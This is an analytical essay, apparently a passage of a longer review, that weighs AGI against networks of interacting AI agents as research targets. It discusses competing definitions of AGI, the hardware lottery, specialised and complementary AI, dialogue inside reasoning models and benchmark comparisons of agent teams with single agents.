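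Aiming at networks could also lead to a local optimum. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) criticize the focus on agents much as Han criticizes the focus on AGI. They think researchers build agents because people naturally see the world in terms of beings with beliefs and intentions. A language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and they think calling this "planning" adds nothing to the mathematics and may lead researchers to imitate vague mental states. They would rather see more work on the dynamics of whole systems, models of the world, and computing with the physical properties of materials.

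If they are right, a field that gave up AGI for networks of agents might only be moving from one poor local optimum to another. The objection applies most strongly to patchwork AGI and societies of agents, and less to Drexler's services, which need no aims of their own. It even applies to active inference, the theory behind Friston's ecosystems, although both authors work at the Active Inference Institute. They think intelligence may emerge from interactions in distributed systems, so they do not oppose networks as such. They also have not shown how good the optimum they prefer would be.

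### The cost of turning back

The strongest evidence that it can be hard for a field to change direction comes from computer hardware. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks were held back for so long partly because training them requires huge numbers of simple calculations, which ordinary processors handled too slowly. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, turned out to be very good at this work. In Hooker's example, a task that had taken 16,000 ordinary processor cores soon needed only two cores and four graphics chips.

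Chipmakers have since designed hardware for successful neural networks, which makes unusual approaches harder to pursue. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations run poorly on existing chips. She estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, which is more than most researchers can spend on an unproven idea. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip design specialists, calls an unconventional idea on present chips "at best a high-risk long shot".

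*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same reasoning to generative AI. Chips that suit Transformers, the design behind most large language models, may lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which typically refines a whole passage at once, while a standard language model writes it piece by piece. The paper also notes that the lottery usefully concentrates effort on methods that work now. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say how research would have gone on different machines.

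This makes it plausible that turning back would be difficult, but it is more relevant to the choice between kinds of model than to the choice between AGI and networks. The agents in today's networks are mostly Transformers too, and they run on the same chips. A laboratory that switched from building one outstanding model to organising a thousand good ones could keep its data centres and most of its software. Hardware would be a serious obstacle only if the better alternative were something like Gardner and Baulin's computing materials. A network might even be harder to leave than a single system, because once the agents of thousands of firms depend on the same protocols, no firm can change those protocols alone.

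Aiming at a fixed target may also have drawbacks inside the models themselves. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley and Lehman co-wrote, compares two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time, with no fixed target. The researchers trained the second by the standard method to copy that skull, and it succeeded.

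The difference appeared when they altered one connection at a time. In the bred network, changing a single connection could widen the mouth or close one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, similar changes produced meaningless distortions. The researchers explain that the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later pictures could reuse the symmetry. The other network was trained directly to produce the skull, and it built the left and right sides separately. The breeding algorithm alone doesn't seem to account for the difference, because in an earlier experiment that they cite, the same kind of algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it had a Picbreeder image as its explicit target.

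If large models are like the trained network, a laboratory could reach AGI by a direct route and find that its system passes every test but is very hard to build on. That would be a local optimum in a fairly literal sense. But the likeness is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single method of addition. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar and colleagues can't say whether it acquired one general method or just learned to cover more cases. They also do not claim that open-ended breeding is a better way to build AI. If large models do have this flaw, a network of them would also be hard to build on.

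The last kind of problem affects organisations that use AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "generality debt", one of six traps in their paper, to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will eventually have to make. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. A hospital might buy a general assistant before deciding which tasks it should do or what counts as a serious mistake. Staff on each ward would work out their own way of using it. Two years later, the hospital would have to make the same decisions and also undo a dozen sets of habits.

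Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and the variety of data it can take in. They complain that in most papers, researchers never specify which meaning they intend. It is also hard to test whether a system meets a vague aim. Engineers usually test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work everywhere has no such conditions.

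Generality can also make changes cheaper. If the hospital had bought a scheduling program and then needed help with discharge letters, it would have had to buy something else, but it can give a general assistant new instructions. The same may be true of research. A general system that is good at programming could rewrite software for an unfamiliar chip, or build a first version of an idea that no funder would pay a team to try. In the example of the ten designs, the engineer could then test seven for what two used to cost, and could routinely afford a long jump. On this view, AGI would be a good place to stop for a while even if it were not the best design, because it would make the others cheaper to explore.

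This reply is convincing when the obstacle to switching is labour, such as rewriting code or repeating experiments, but much less so when someone benefits from not switching. An AI system may be able to adapt a promising method to a rival chip in an afternoon, but the company that has just filled its data centres with the old chips will still want to use them.

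## Whether AGI is a definite goal, and whether the field needs a single goal

The local-optimum argument depends on AGI being definite enough for a field to move towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who contributed the ideas of the goal lottery and generality debt, doubt that it is. In their position paper, they describe four more traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse, and conclude that AI research would do better without a single overall goal.

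### Four more traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume they mean the same thing by it. Most popular articles and marketing take the meaning of AGI for granted, although researchers disagree about what it is and how to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to hiding this disagreement, because people who think they already agree on a goal have no reason to discuss it. They don't object to the disagreement itself, and they compare AGI with privacy, where arguing over the meaning of the word helps the idea adapt to new technology.

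Even a careful scale can add to the confusion about whether AGI has arrived. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of Google DeepMind's levels still rated the best systems as "emerging AGI" but not "competent AGI", which readers could take as either a yes or a no.

"Supercharging bad science" means that vague goals encourage claims that nobody can properly test. In one of the paper's examples, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this ability matched what the word means when applied to people. Vague goals also make it easier for researchers to try many things, find one that works and present it as if they had predicted it, because almost any result can count as "progress towards AGI".

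"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice between values as a technical matter. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", which looks purely mathematical but measures only how well an agent achieves its goals. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), points out that intelligence could also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. A field that ignores this ability will tend to build systems that serve their designers' goals and can't question them.

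"Normalized exclusion" means excluding the people AI affects, and experts from other disciplines, from the choice of goals. The example is image recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas. The fault persisted for more than eight years after its discovery. AGI is supposed to serve everyone, but few organisations can afford the computing power to pursue it, so few people choose what it will be.

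Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AGI aggravates these problems, not that the problems began with it. They support this with examples but don't measure how much worse AGI makes things. One of the examples, the gorilla case, can be explained without referring to AGI.

Hanna and Bender go further and argue that the vagueness helps people who promote AGI avoid accountability. They say that promises of AGI also helped motivate the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. It is harder to hold a company to a promise if nobody can tell whether the company has kept it, but that doesn't show that the vagueness is deliberate. They cite Mark Zuckerberg as having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, but he may have lacked one without intending to avoid accountability.

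The position paper recommends specific goals, many goals instead of one, and a wider range of people to choose them. For example, "reduce the number of fractures that emergency doctors miss" is specific enough for a hospital to tell whether a project has succeeded. Having many goals would mean spreading computing resources more evenly among different kinds of research. The people choosing them should include users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

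### Whether a better definition would be enough

One reply is that AGI just needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the levels of AGI proposed at Google DeepMind may avoid some of the traps, and they admit that someone might yet find a way to keep the goal without the problems. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt the levels, which borrow from a standard scale for self-driving cars. That scale also looked like neutral vocabulary, but its critics argue that it promoted a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport.

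The definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 is a good test of the reply because it is much more definite than most. It lists tasks for each of ten abilities, and anyone can grade a system by hand. For example, an examiner can test long-term memory by checking whether a system remembers the gist of a story it read earlier.

The paper's list of 33 authors is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Marcus, one of the 33, signed because he wanted a better account of what makes a mind flexible and general, and because he thinks economic definitions miss the point. The iPhone, for example, has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars but is not considered AGI. But he added that he was "in no way committed to the particulars". He thought companies could game the benchmarks and some of the weights were fairly arbitrary, and he hoped the paper would not permanently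 lock in the current understanding of intelligence.

Others have also criticized the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would still get nine points for its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that with averaging, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it.

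GPT-5's total score depends heavily on how the ten abilities are weighted. It did very well on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but averaged only 40% on the other seven. With equal weights, its total was 57%. If those three strong abilities had counted for 20% each and the other seven had shared the rest equally, the total would have been 74%. If the three had counted for 5% each, it would have been about 49%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-5 and GPT-4 a total of zero, because both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

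None of these changes alters the final goal, since a system with full marks in everything scores 100% by any of the methods. But a field also needs a target to measure its progress and decide what to work on next, and the weights are crucial for both. A laboratory guided by the geometric mean would have to work on memory before anything else, while one guided by the plain average could have gained up to seven points just by making GPT-5 faster.

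The list of abilities is also open to dispute. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a different list of ten. Both lists include reasoning and memory, but the newer one adds attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). It leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately. The adults in their comparison group need only have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard, because a score of 100% requires mastery in every area, which is more than they would expect of a college graduate.

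A laboratory could aim at either list, so better definitions make AGI a more definite goal, but they haven't made it a single one. Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about what AI can do will settle the matter, because people who define AGI differently disagree about what counts as an achievement.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three answers to the call for better definitions. One is that people often want AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This answer will persuade only those who already accept the recommendations. It is an argument against making AGI the field's only goal, but not against making it one of several. The ten-ability definition is specific, and one laboratory could pursue it while others worked on fractures.

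Their answer about hype is better. They argue that however carefully researchers define AGI, the word's cultural significance lets people attach utopias and disasters to it when they want more money or power. Later events support this argument. By September 2026 several careful definitions were in print, yet Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI without naming one. Dropping the word would achieve little, though, if the same people said "superintelligence" instead, as Masayoshi Son already does.

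The remaining answer, from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is that if the field must have an overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is vaguer than AGI and fits poorly with their own demand for specific goals. It also doesn't exclude AGI, since OpenAI already promises in its charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity. It works better as a check on other goals, because there are established ways to find out whether a product meets the needs of patients or customers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want the people affected to help decide what counts as a benefit through a democratic process. That would take a long time, but it would give someone the job of working out the details.

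### Intelligence in individuals and in groups

*Unsocial Intelligence* also argues that most talk of AGI treats intelligence as a property of individuals. It distinguishes "ontological individualism", the view that intelligence belongs to a single person or system, from "methodological individualism", the practice of testing that person or system alone. A definition can make both assumptions and still include social skills. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can work out what other people believe, but both assign the score to a single system.

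The paper cites a study of community groups that managed local forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had housework to do. Excluding women made the groups less efficient as well as less fair. Testing the members' individual intelligence would not have revealed this, because the problem was who could attend.

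If researchers evaluated groups rather than individual models, they would run different tests. Suppose a hospital is choosing software to help decide which emergency patients to see first. Researchers usually test such software by giving it written cases and counting its correct answers. To test its effect on the group, they would introduce it in some hospitals and not in others, and compare how long urgent patients waited. A model with slightly worse answers might do better on this test if it flagged its uncertainty clearly or if nurses could easily overrule it. Developers would then have a reason to work on those features and on the procedures for using the model.

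Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart suggest that social tests could also reveal harms that now appear only after release. But they find it hard to picture what AI would be like if the field had concentrated on groups, and they don't know whether it would be ethically better. They add that building neither kind of system is also an option, and that the collective intelligence of all humanity may be impossible to measure.

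### Specialised and complementary systems

Some researchers prefer a third target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors, argues that even people are not general. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, but he is much worse than the best chess programs and seems good only in comparison with other people. Demis Hassabis, with support from Elon Musk, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems are of no interest to anyone, and a machine that could handle the same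 problems as people could be well worth building.

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that the main definitions of AGI all fail this test. They say the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general when they are not. Hendrycks and colleagues could meet most of this objection by changing the name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when a whole field adopts them, and that the name AGI has encouraged researchers to imitate people.

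The paper proposes aiming for AI that can learn to surpass people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The measure of progress would be how quickly a system learns something new. Although the paper's title emphasises specialisation, this is a very general learner. The learner would then produce specialised systems, such as one for predicting protein structures and another for folding laundry. Where a job needs several of these systems, engineers would combine them, which brings the proposal close to Drexler's AI services.

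Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorem has little bearing on the problems people actually have, because those share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and can hurt when they compete for a model's capacity. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a given field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, is good evidence for specialists, while general models that do research-level mathematics are good evidence for the other side. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that some large models specialise internally, by sending each query to only part of the model. But if that counts as specialisation, laboratories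 already build the kind of system the paper recommends.

The proposal also does not clearly meet its own standard of assessability. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful, and leave that to others. But nobody can measure the speed of learning without a list of tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and plumbing in a year, and another does the reverse, ranking them requires deciding how much plumbing matters relative to chess. The same difficulty arose with the weights in the ten-ability definition.

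Marcus makes a more practical, near-term case for specialised tools. In October 2025 he cited a finding that 95% of companies that had run AI pilots saw little or no return, and he offered Waymo, the self-driving car company, as a better model. The finding concerns the general tools of 2025, so it is weak evidence about what the field should aim at in the long run.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, would rather have AI that complements people. They point out that there is no shortage of humans, so there is little need to make artificial ones. They also object on moral grounds, because a machine with a human-like psychology might suffer, and they think that building one to work for people would be building a slave.

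In their account, people almost always think with the help of some "other intelligence", and the proper goal of AI is to improve the combination. They think AI should take over necessary tasks that people do badly, such as staying alert through a long flight. It should also be a good team member that recognises when it can't solve a problem alone and asks the right person or machine for help. AlphaFold is a limited colleague by this standard, because its user sets a goal and then leaves it to work. For more creative problems, they think people and AI may need to work out the intermediate goals together.

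This is close to a network of people and AI systems, but the "other intelligence" can be as simple as a notebook or a shopping list. The goal is still fairly easy to test, because researchers can compare what people achieve with and without a system. It becomes harder to interpret when the system is much better than the person. The best chess programs would probably gain nothing from Carlsen's advice, so the pair would play best if he left every move to the program. Dietrich and colleagues would then have to decide whether they value the combination for its results or because it keeps people involved.

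### Whether a network is any more definite

The questions raised about AGI's vagueness also apply to "a network of interacting intelligences". The phrase can easily make people seem to agree when they don't. Michael Jordan and the researchers behind patchwork AGI could all say they work on networks, while disagreeing about whether people must be members and what the network is for.

It can also lead to bad science. The claim that a team of agents shows "collective intelligence" is no better than the claim about imagination unless researchers specify who belongs to the team, how the members interact and what they are comparing the team with. Tomašev and colleagues are more precise when they suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, although researchers would have to rule out success that comes only from having more agents.

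Jordan handles values better than most writers on AGI because he makes social welfare an explicit part of the design. Calling a system a "network" doesn't by itself do that, and the forestry groups show that people can belong to a network without having a say in it.

Networks of AI agents already exist, such as the one in the AI Village, so the goal of building a network gives a laboratory no direction. Even a vague idea of AGI gives some direction, because it implies systems that do more tasks and do them better. A network can grow larger and busier while its results get worse. Supporters of networks therefore need a measure of what makes one network better than another, and that measure would then be their real target.

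| Target | What researchers could measure | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Scores on ten abilities | Which abilities to include and how to weight them |
| Adaptable AI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Time needed to learn a new task | Which tasks are useful |
| Complementary AI (Dietrich and colleagues) | What people achieve with and without the system | What to do when the person no longer helps |
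| Network of interacting intelligences | What the group achieves compared with its members | Who belongs, and what the network is for |

### One goal or many

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise AGI but still want a single guiding goal. They argue that precise measurement speeds up progress, and that their target would encourage many kinds of system because different tasks need different specialists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather start without a single goal. They cite research finding that groups with varied approaches solve problems better, and they accept a unifying goal only in some circumstances, such as when people must act together on climate change.

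Medicine suggests that a field can do without a single definite goal. Everyone in it wants people to be healthier, but that aim is too broad to help researchers much in choosing what to work on. People with much narrower aims developed vaccines, anaesthetics and artificial hips, and they measured their success in different ways. The comparison is weaker for AI in one respect, because a single large model can serve many purposes and is very expensive to train. If funders divided computing power evenly among a hundred projects, perhaps none would have enough to train such a model. But a field can have many goals without dividing computing power equally, and several projects with different goals can use the same model.

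It is less clear who could bring this about. The position paper addresses researchers, but it also says that companies are better placed to set the field's goals because they own so much of the computing power. If a university department stopped describing its work as a step towards AGI, those companies could still train the same models.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI matters more for contracts and laws than for research. If one takes effect when AGI arrives, someone has to decide when it has arrived. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise it. Safety researchers can do much of their work, such as finding out whether a model deceives its users, without first deciding whether the model is AGI.

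## Whether groups of AI systems can do more than single ones

A network of AI systems would be a poor target if one better system could do the same work for less. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue, mainly from history and psychology, that the most powerful AI will have to be social. Other researchers have tested more directly whether groups do better, by giving the same tasks to teams and to single agents.

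### The argument from evolution

Evans and colleagues argue that every earlier jump in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They also see reasoning as a social process, even when one mind does it alone. They conclude that the next jump will come from societies of AI agents and people, and that the usual picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong".

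The historical claim rests on a few examples. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, regardless of how difficult their habitat was. Language then let people build on knowledge they hadn't worked out themselves, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. Bratton and colleagues start the series much earlier, with the evolution of multicellular life.

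Not all of these examples fit the claim. The idea about primates, called the social brain hypothesis, is that life in larger groups favoured animals with more capable brains, so the result was an improvement in individuals. Organisation also depends on members who can make use of it, since chimpanzees live in groups too and have never invented writing. Many-celled life fits poorly because the cells lost their independence and together became one animal, so someone who expects a single AGI built from many parts could cite the same history.

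The claim is strongest for writing and law, but the explanation for those cases may not apply to machines. Over the past few thousand years, people could not enlarge their brains, copy an expert or live for 500 years, so better organisation was one of the few ways left to achieve more. Developers can enlarge a model, copy it and keep it running for as long as they pay for the electricity.

The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes this objection in economic terms. People need markets and institutions because they learn slowly, lose information when they pass it on, have to negotiate and can't share their internal states. The essay suggests that AGI may have none of these limits. One mind could split into several and merge again, and copies could share what they learn by exchanging weights, the numbers that store a model's learning.

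But machines have limits too. A model can take in only so much text at once, and it writes out its reasoning one piece after another, so even a very capable single copy needs time. Much information will also stay divided for reasons other than the limits of human brains. A hospital and an insurer, for example, won't pool their records just because one model could read them all. The agents in today's teams also remain separate and mostly send each other written messages, as people do, so some of the reasons people organise still apply to them.

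The claim about reasoning draws on work by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved as a social process in which people test one another's views. In experiments, groups also outperform individuals on many reasoning tasks. This evidence is about people, but Evans and colleagues think the same pattern has now emerged in AI models.

### Dialogue inside one model

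Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, investigates whether this reasoning works like a conversation.

They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without special training in reasoning. The most useful comparisons are between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and between QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen-2.5, because the models in each pair were trained from the same base model.

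To detect dialogue, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each piece of reasoning: asking a question and then answering it, shifting to a new perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Its ratings agreed with a human rater's at about 0.76 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis compared models on the same problems and adjusted for length, so a model couldn't score higher just by writing more.

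DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B, at 46, 38 and 34 points. These behaviours were rare in models of any size without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 also used them more on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, it kept raising objections to its own ideas, while DeepSeek-V3 went through the steps without correcting itself and got the answer wrong.

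Gemini also divided the reasoning among separate voices, such as a sceptical checker and a voice that recalled similar chemical reactions. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested its ability to do this on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not that a model's reasoning contains several voices, since one person who keeps changing their mind might also write "wait, that can't be right".

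The researchers then tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One of the 32,768 features responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and about 66% of its activity occurs in conversations. The researchers strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

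The model normally solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. It solved 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the feature and 23.8% when they weakened it. With the feature strengthened, the model also showed all four conversational behaviours more often and checked its results much more.

This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational feature gave accuracy only about four points higher than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain seems to come from something particular to surprise. A person who says "oh!" during a calculation has often just noticed a mistake, which helps even outside conversation.

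In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, to play Countdown. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for dialogue. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also began to question and contradict itself more often, and by step 120 it was calling itself "we". Shifts of perspective became less common after about step 160, when the model could find answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the perspectives seem to have competed more than they cooperated.

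Finally, the researchers prepared some models with correct solutions written as dialogues between several characters, and others with correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. The models then went through the same training as before.

| Model and stage of training | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
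| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

A Qwen model without this preparation eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogues, so the dialogues sped up Qwen's learning without raising its final performance. Models that had learned from Countdown dialogues also improved faster than unprepared ones at a very different task, judging whether political headlines were true.

Evans and colleagues say this conversational structure "causally accounts" for the reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, but the experiments don't establish that much. The interventions used small models, tested mostly on an arithmetic game. The evidence about the large models is a statistical analysis of how their behaviour and accuracy vary together.

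Even if the finding holds for large models, it can support either target. Someone who favours networks can say that if different perspectives help inside one model, they should help more between models with different training, tools and information. Someone who favours AGI can answer that a single model has learned to produce the debate internally, so a team is unnecessary. A single model also has an advantage over a team because each of its "voices" can use everything the others have written. Kim, Lai and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. To choose between the targets, a laboratory would need to know what separate agents add to a model that already generates its own debate.

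### Why a team can do better or worse than its members

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and the group takes the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent.

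If the agents are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the vote takes three times as much computation as asking one agent. Most real groups probably fall between these cases. Even copies of one model can give different answers, because their reasoning includes some randomness.

Teams that divide up a job have a different problem, because they can lose information each time one agent hands work to the next. Suppose a job passes through twenty handovers, and each has a 98% chance of transferring everything the next agent needs. If any failure ruins the job, the team succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need handovers that work 99.5% of the time. A single agent avoids these losses as long as the whole job fits in its memory.

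Groups of AI systems benefit from a reliable way of checking their work. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, only one member of the group has to find it, and that member doesn't have to outvote the others. A check after each handover can also catch a mistake before the next agent builds on it.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions. Single agents got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

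The agents in an independent team work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and combines the results. The members of a decentralised team debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members talk directly.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Teams' change from one agent, best to worst |
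|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% to +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% to −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% to −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% to −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% to −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% to −70% |

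On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied very widely. Teams did well at financial analysis because several agents could work at once, with one reading news, another reading company filings and a third assessing the effects on the business. The financial report that Tomašev and colleagues use to illustrate patchwork AGI is this kind of task, so their example is realistic but suits teams unusually well.

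Teams of agents planned badly in Minecraft because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent had useful work to do. A better orchestrator might have seen that the task wasn't worth dividing, but the team would then have done only about as well as a single agent.

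Teams also needed more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than a single agent for the same performance. By the measure that Kim, Gu and colleagues used, independent teams needed about 1.6 times as many, centralised teams nearly four times and hybrid teams about six times. The paper also cites a report from Anthropic, which built a multi-agent system for research, that agents used 15 times more tokens. The paper doesn't give the baseline for that figure, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

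Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. But the rule is rough, since teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and hardly helped on the command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the rule explains a little over a third of the variation in performance on new data, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. The study also covers only groups of up to four agents. And as models improve, harder tasks become worth attempting, and a single agent may again succeed on those less than 45% of the time.

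Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how often teams gave wrong answers. Teams failed the task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Another much-cited study is *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* by Cemri and colleagues. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites it for the finding that teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost context in handovers or failed to check the work properly. These failure rates are little help in deciding whether to use a team, since a single agent might have failed on the same tasks just as often. The study's list of 14 ways in which teams fail is more useful, though some of them involve badly specified tasks,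 which are a problem for single agents too.

Later work also favours caution. According to Imas and colleagues, Ord found that adding agents helped roughly half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers had based their rules for scaling agent systems on tests without a user. For agents that serve users, the paper puts the burden of proof on the multi-agent design. That seems reasonable for a business choosing software now, because a team of agents costs more and needs more maintenance.

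Most of these results concern teams with simple rules, and Evans and colleagues would expect better rules to help. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have tried one such set of rules in a system called Economy of Minds, where agents bid for the chance to act and then gain or lose virtual money according to what they contributed. The agents gradually developed specialised roles. The institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* presents this as evidence that groups can improve through better rules as well as stronger models. The case for networks as a target would be stronger if such a group also did better than one agent with the same budget.

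### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was far larger than any in these experiments. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at the same time, all running on an internal model and able to message others in their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens in the process. The computer-checkable version took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars".

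This is the best example so far of a large group achieving something important, and it shows why one agent isn't always enough. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would take about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. It might not need to write that many, because a group inevitably repeats some of its own work. But no single agent running at a similar speed could have tried nearly as many approaches in four days.

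It's less clear how much the agents gained from working together. If there were 10,000 agents throughout, the 2.7 million messages would average 270 per agent, or about three an hour, and each agent would have written roughly 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. So most of the writing was probably separate work, although one good message can matter more than many pages of calculation. OpenAI hasn't reported a run with the same number of agents and no communication, which would be the obvious comparison.

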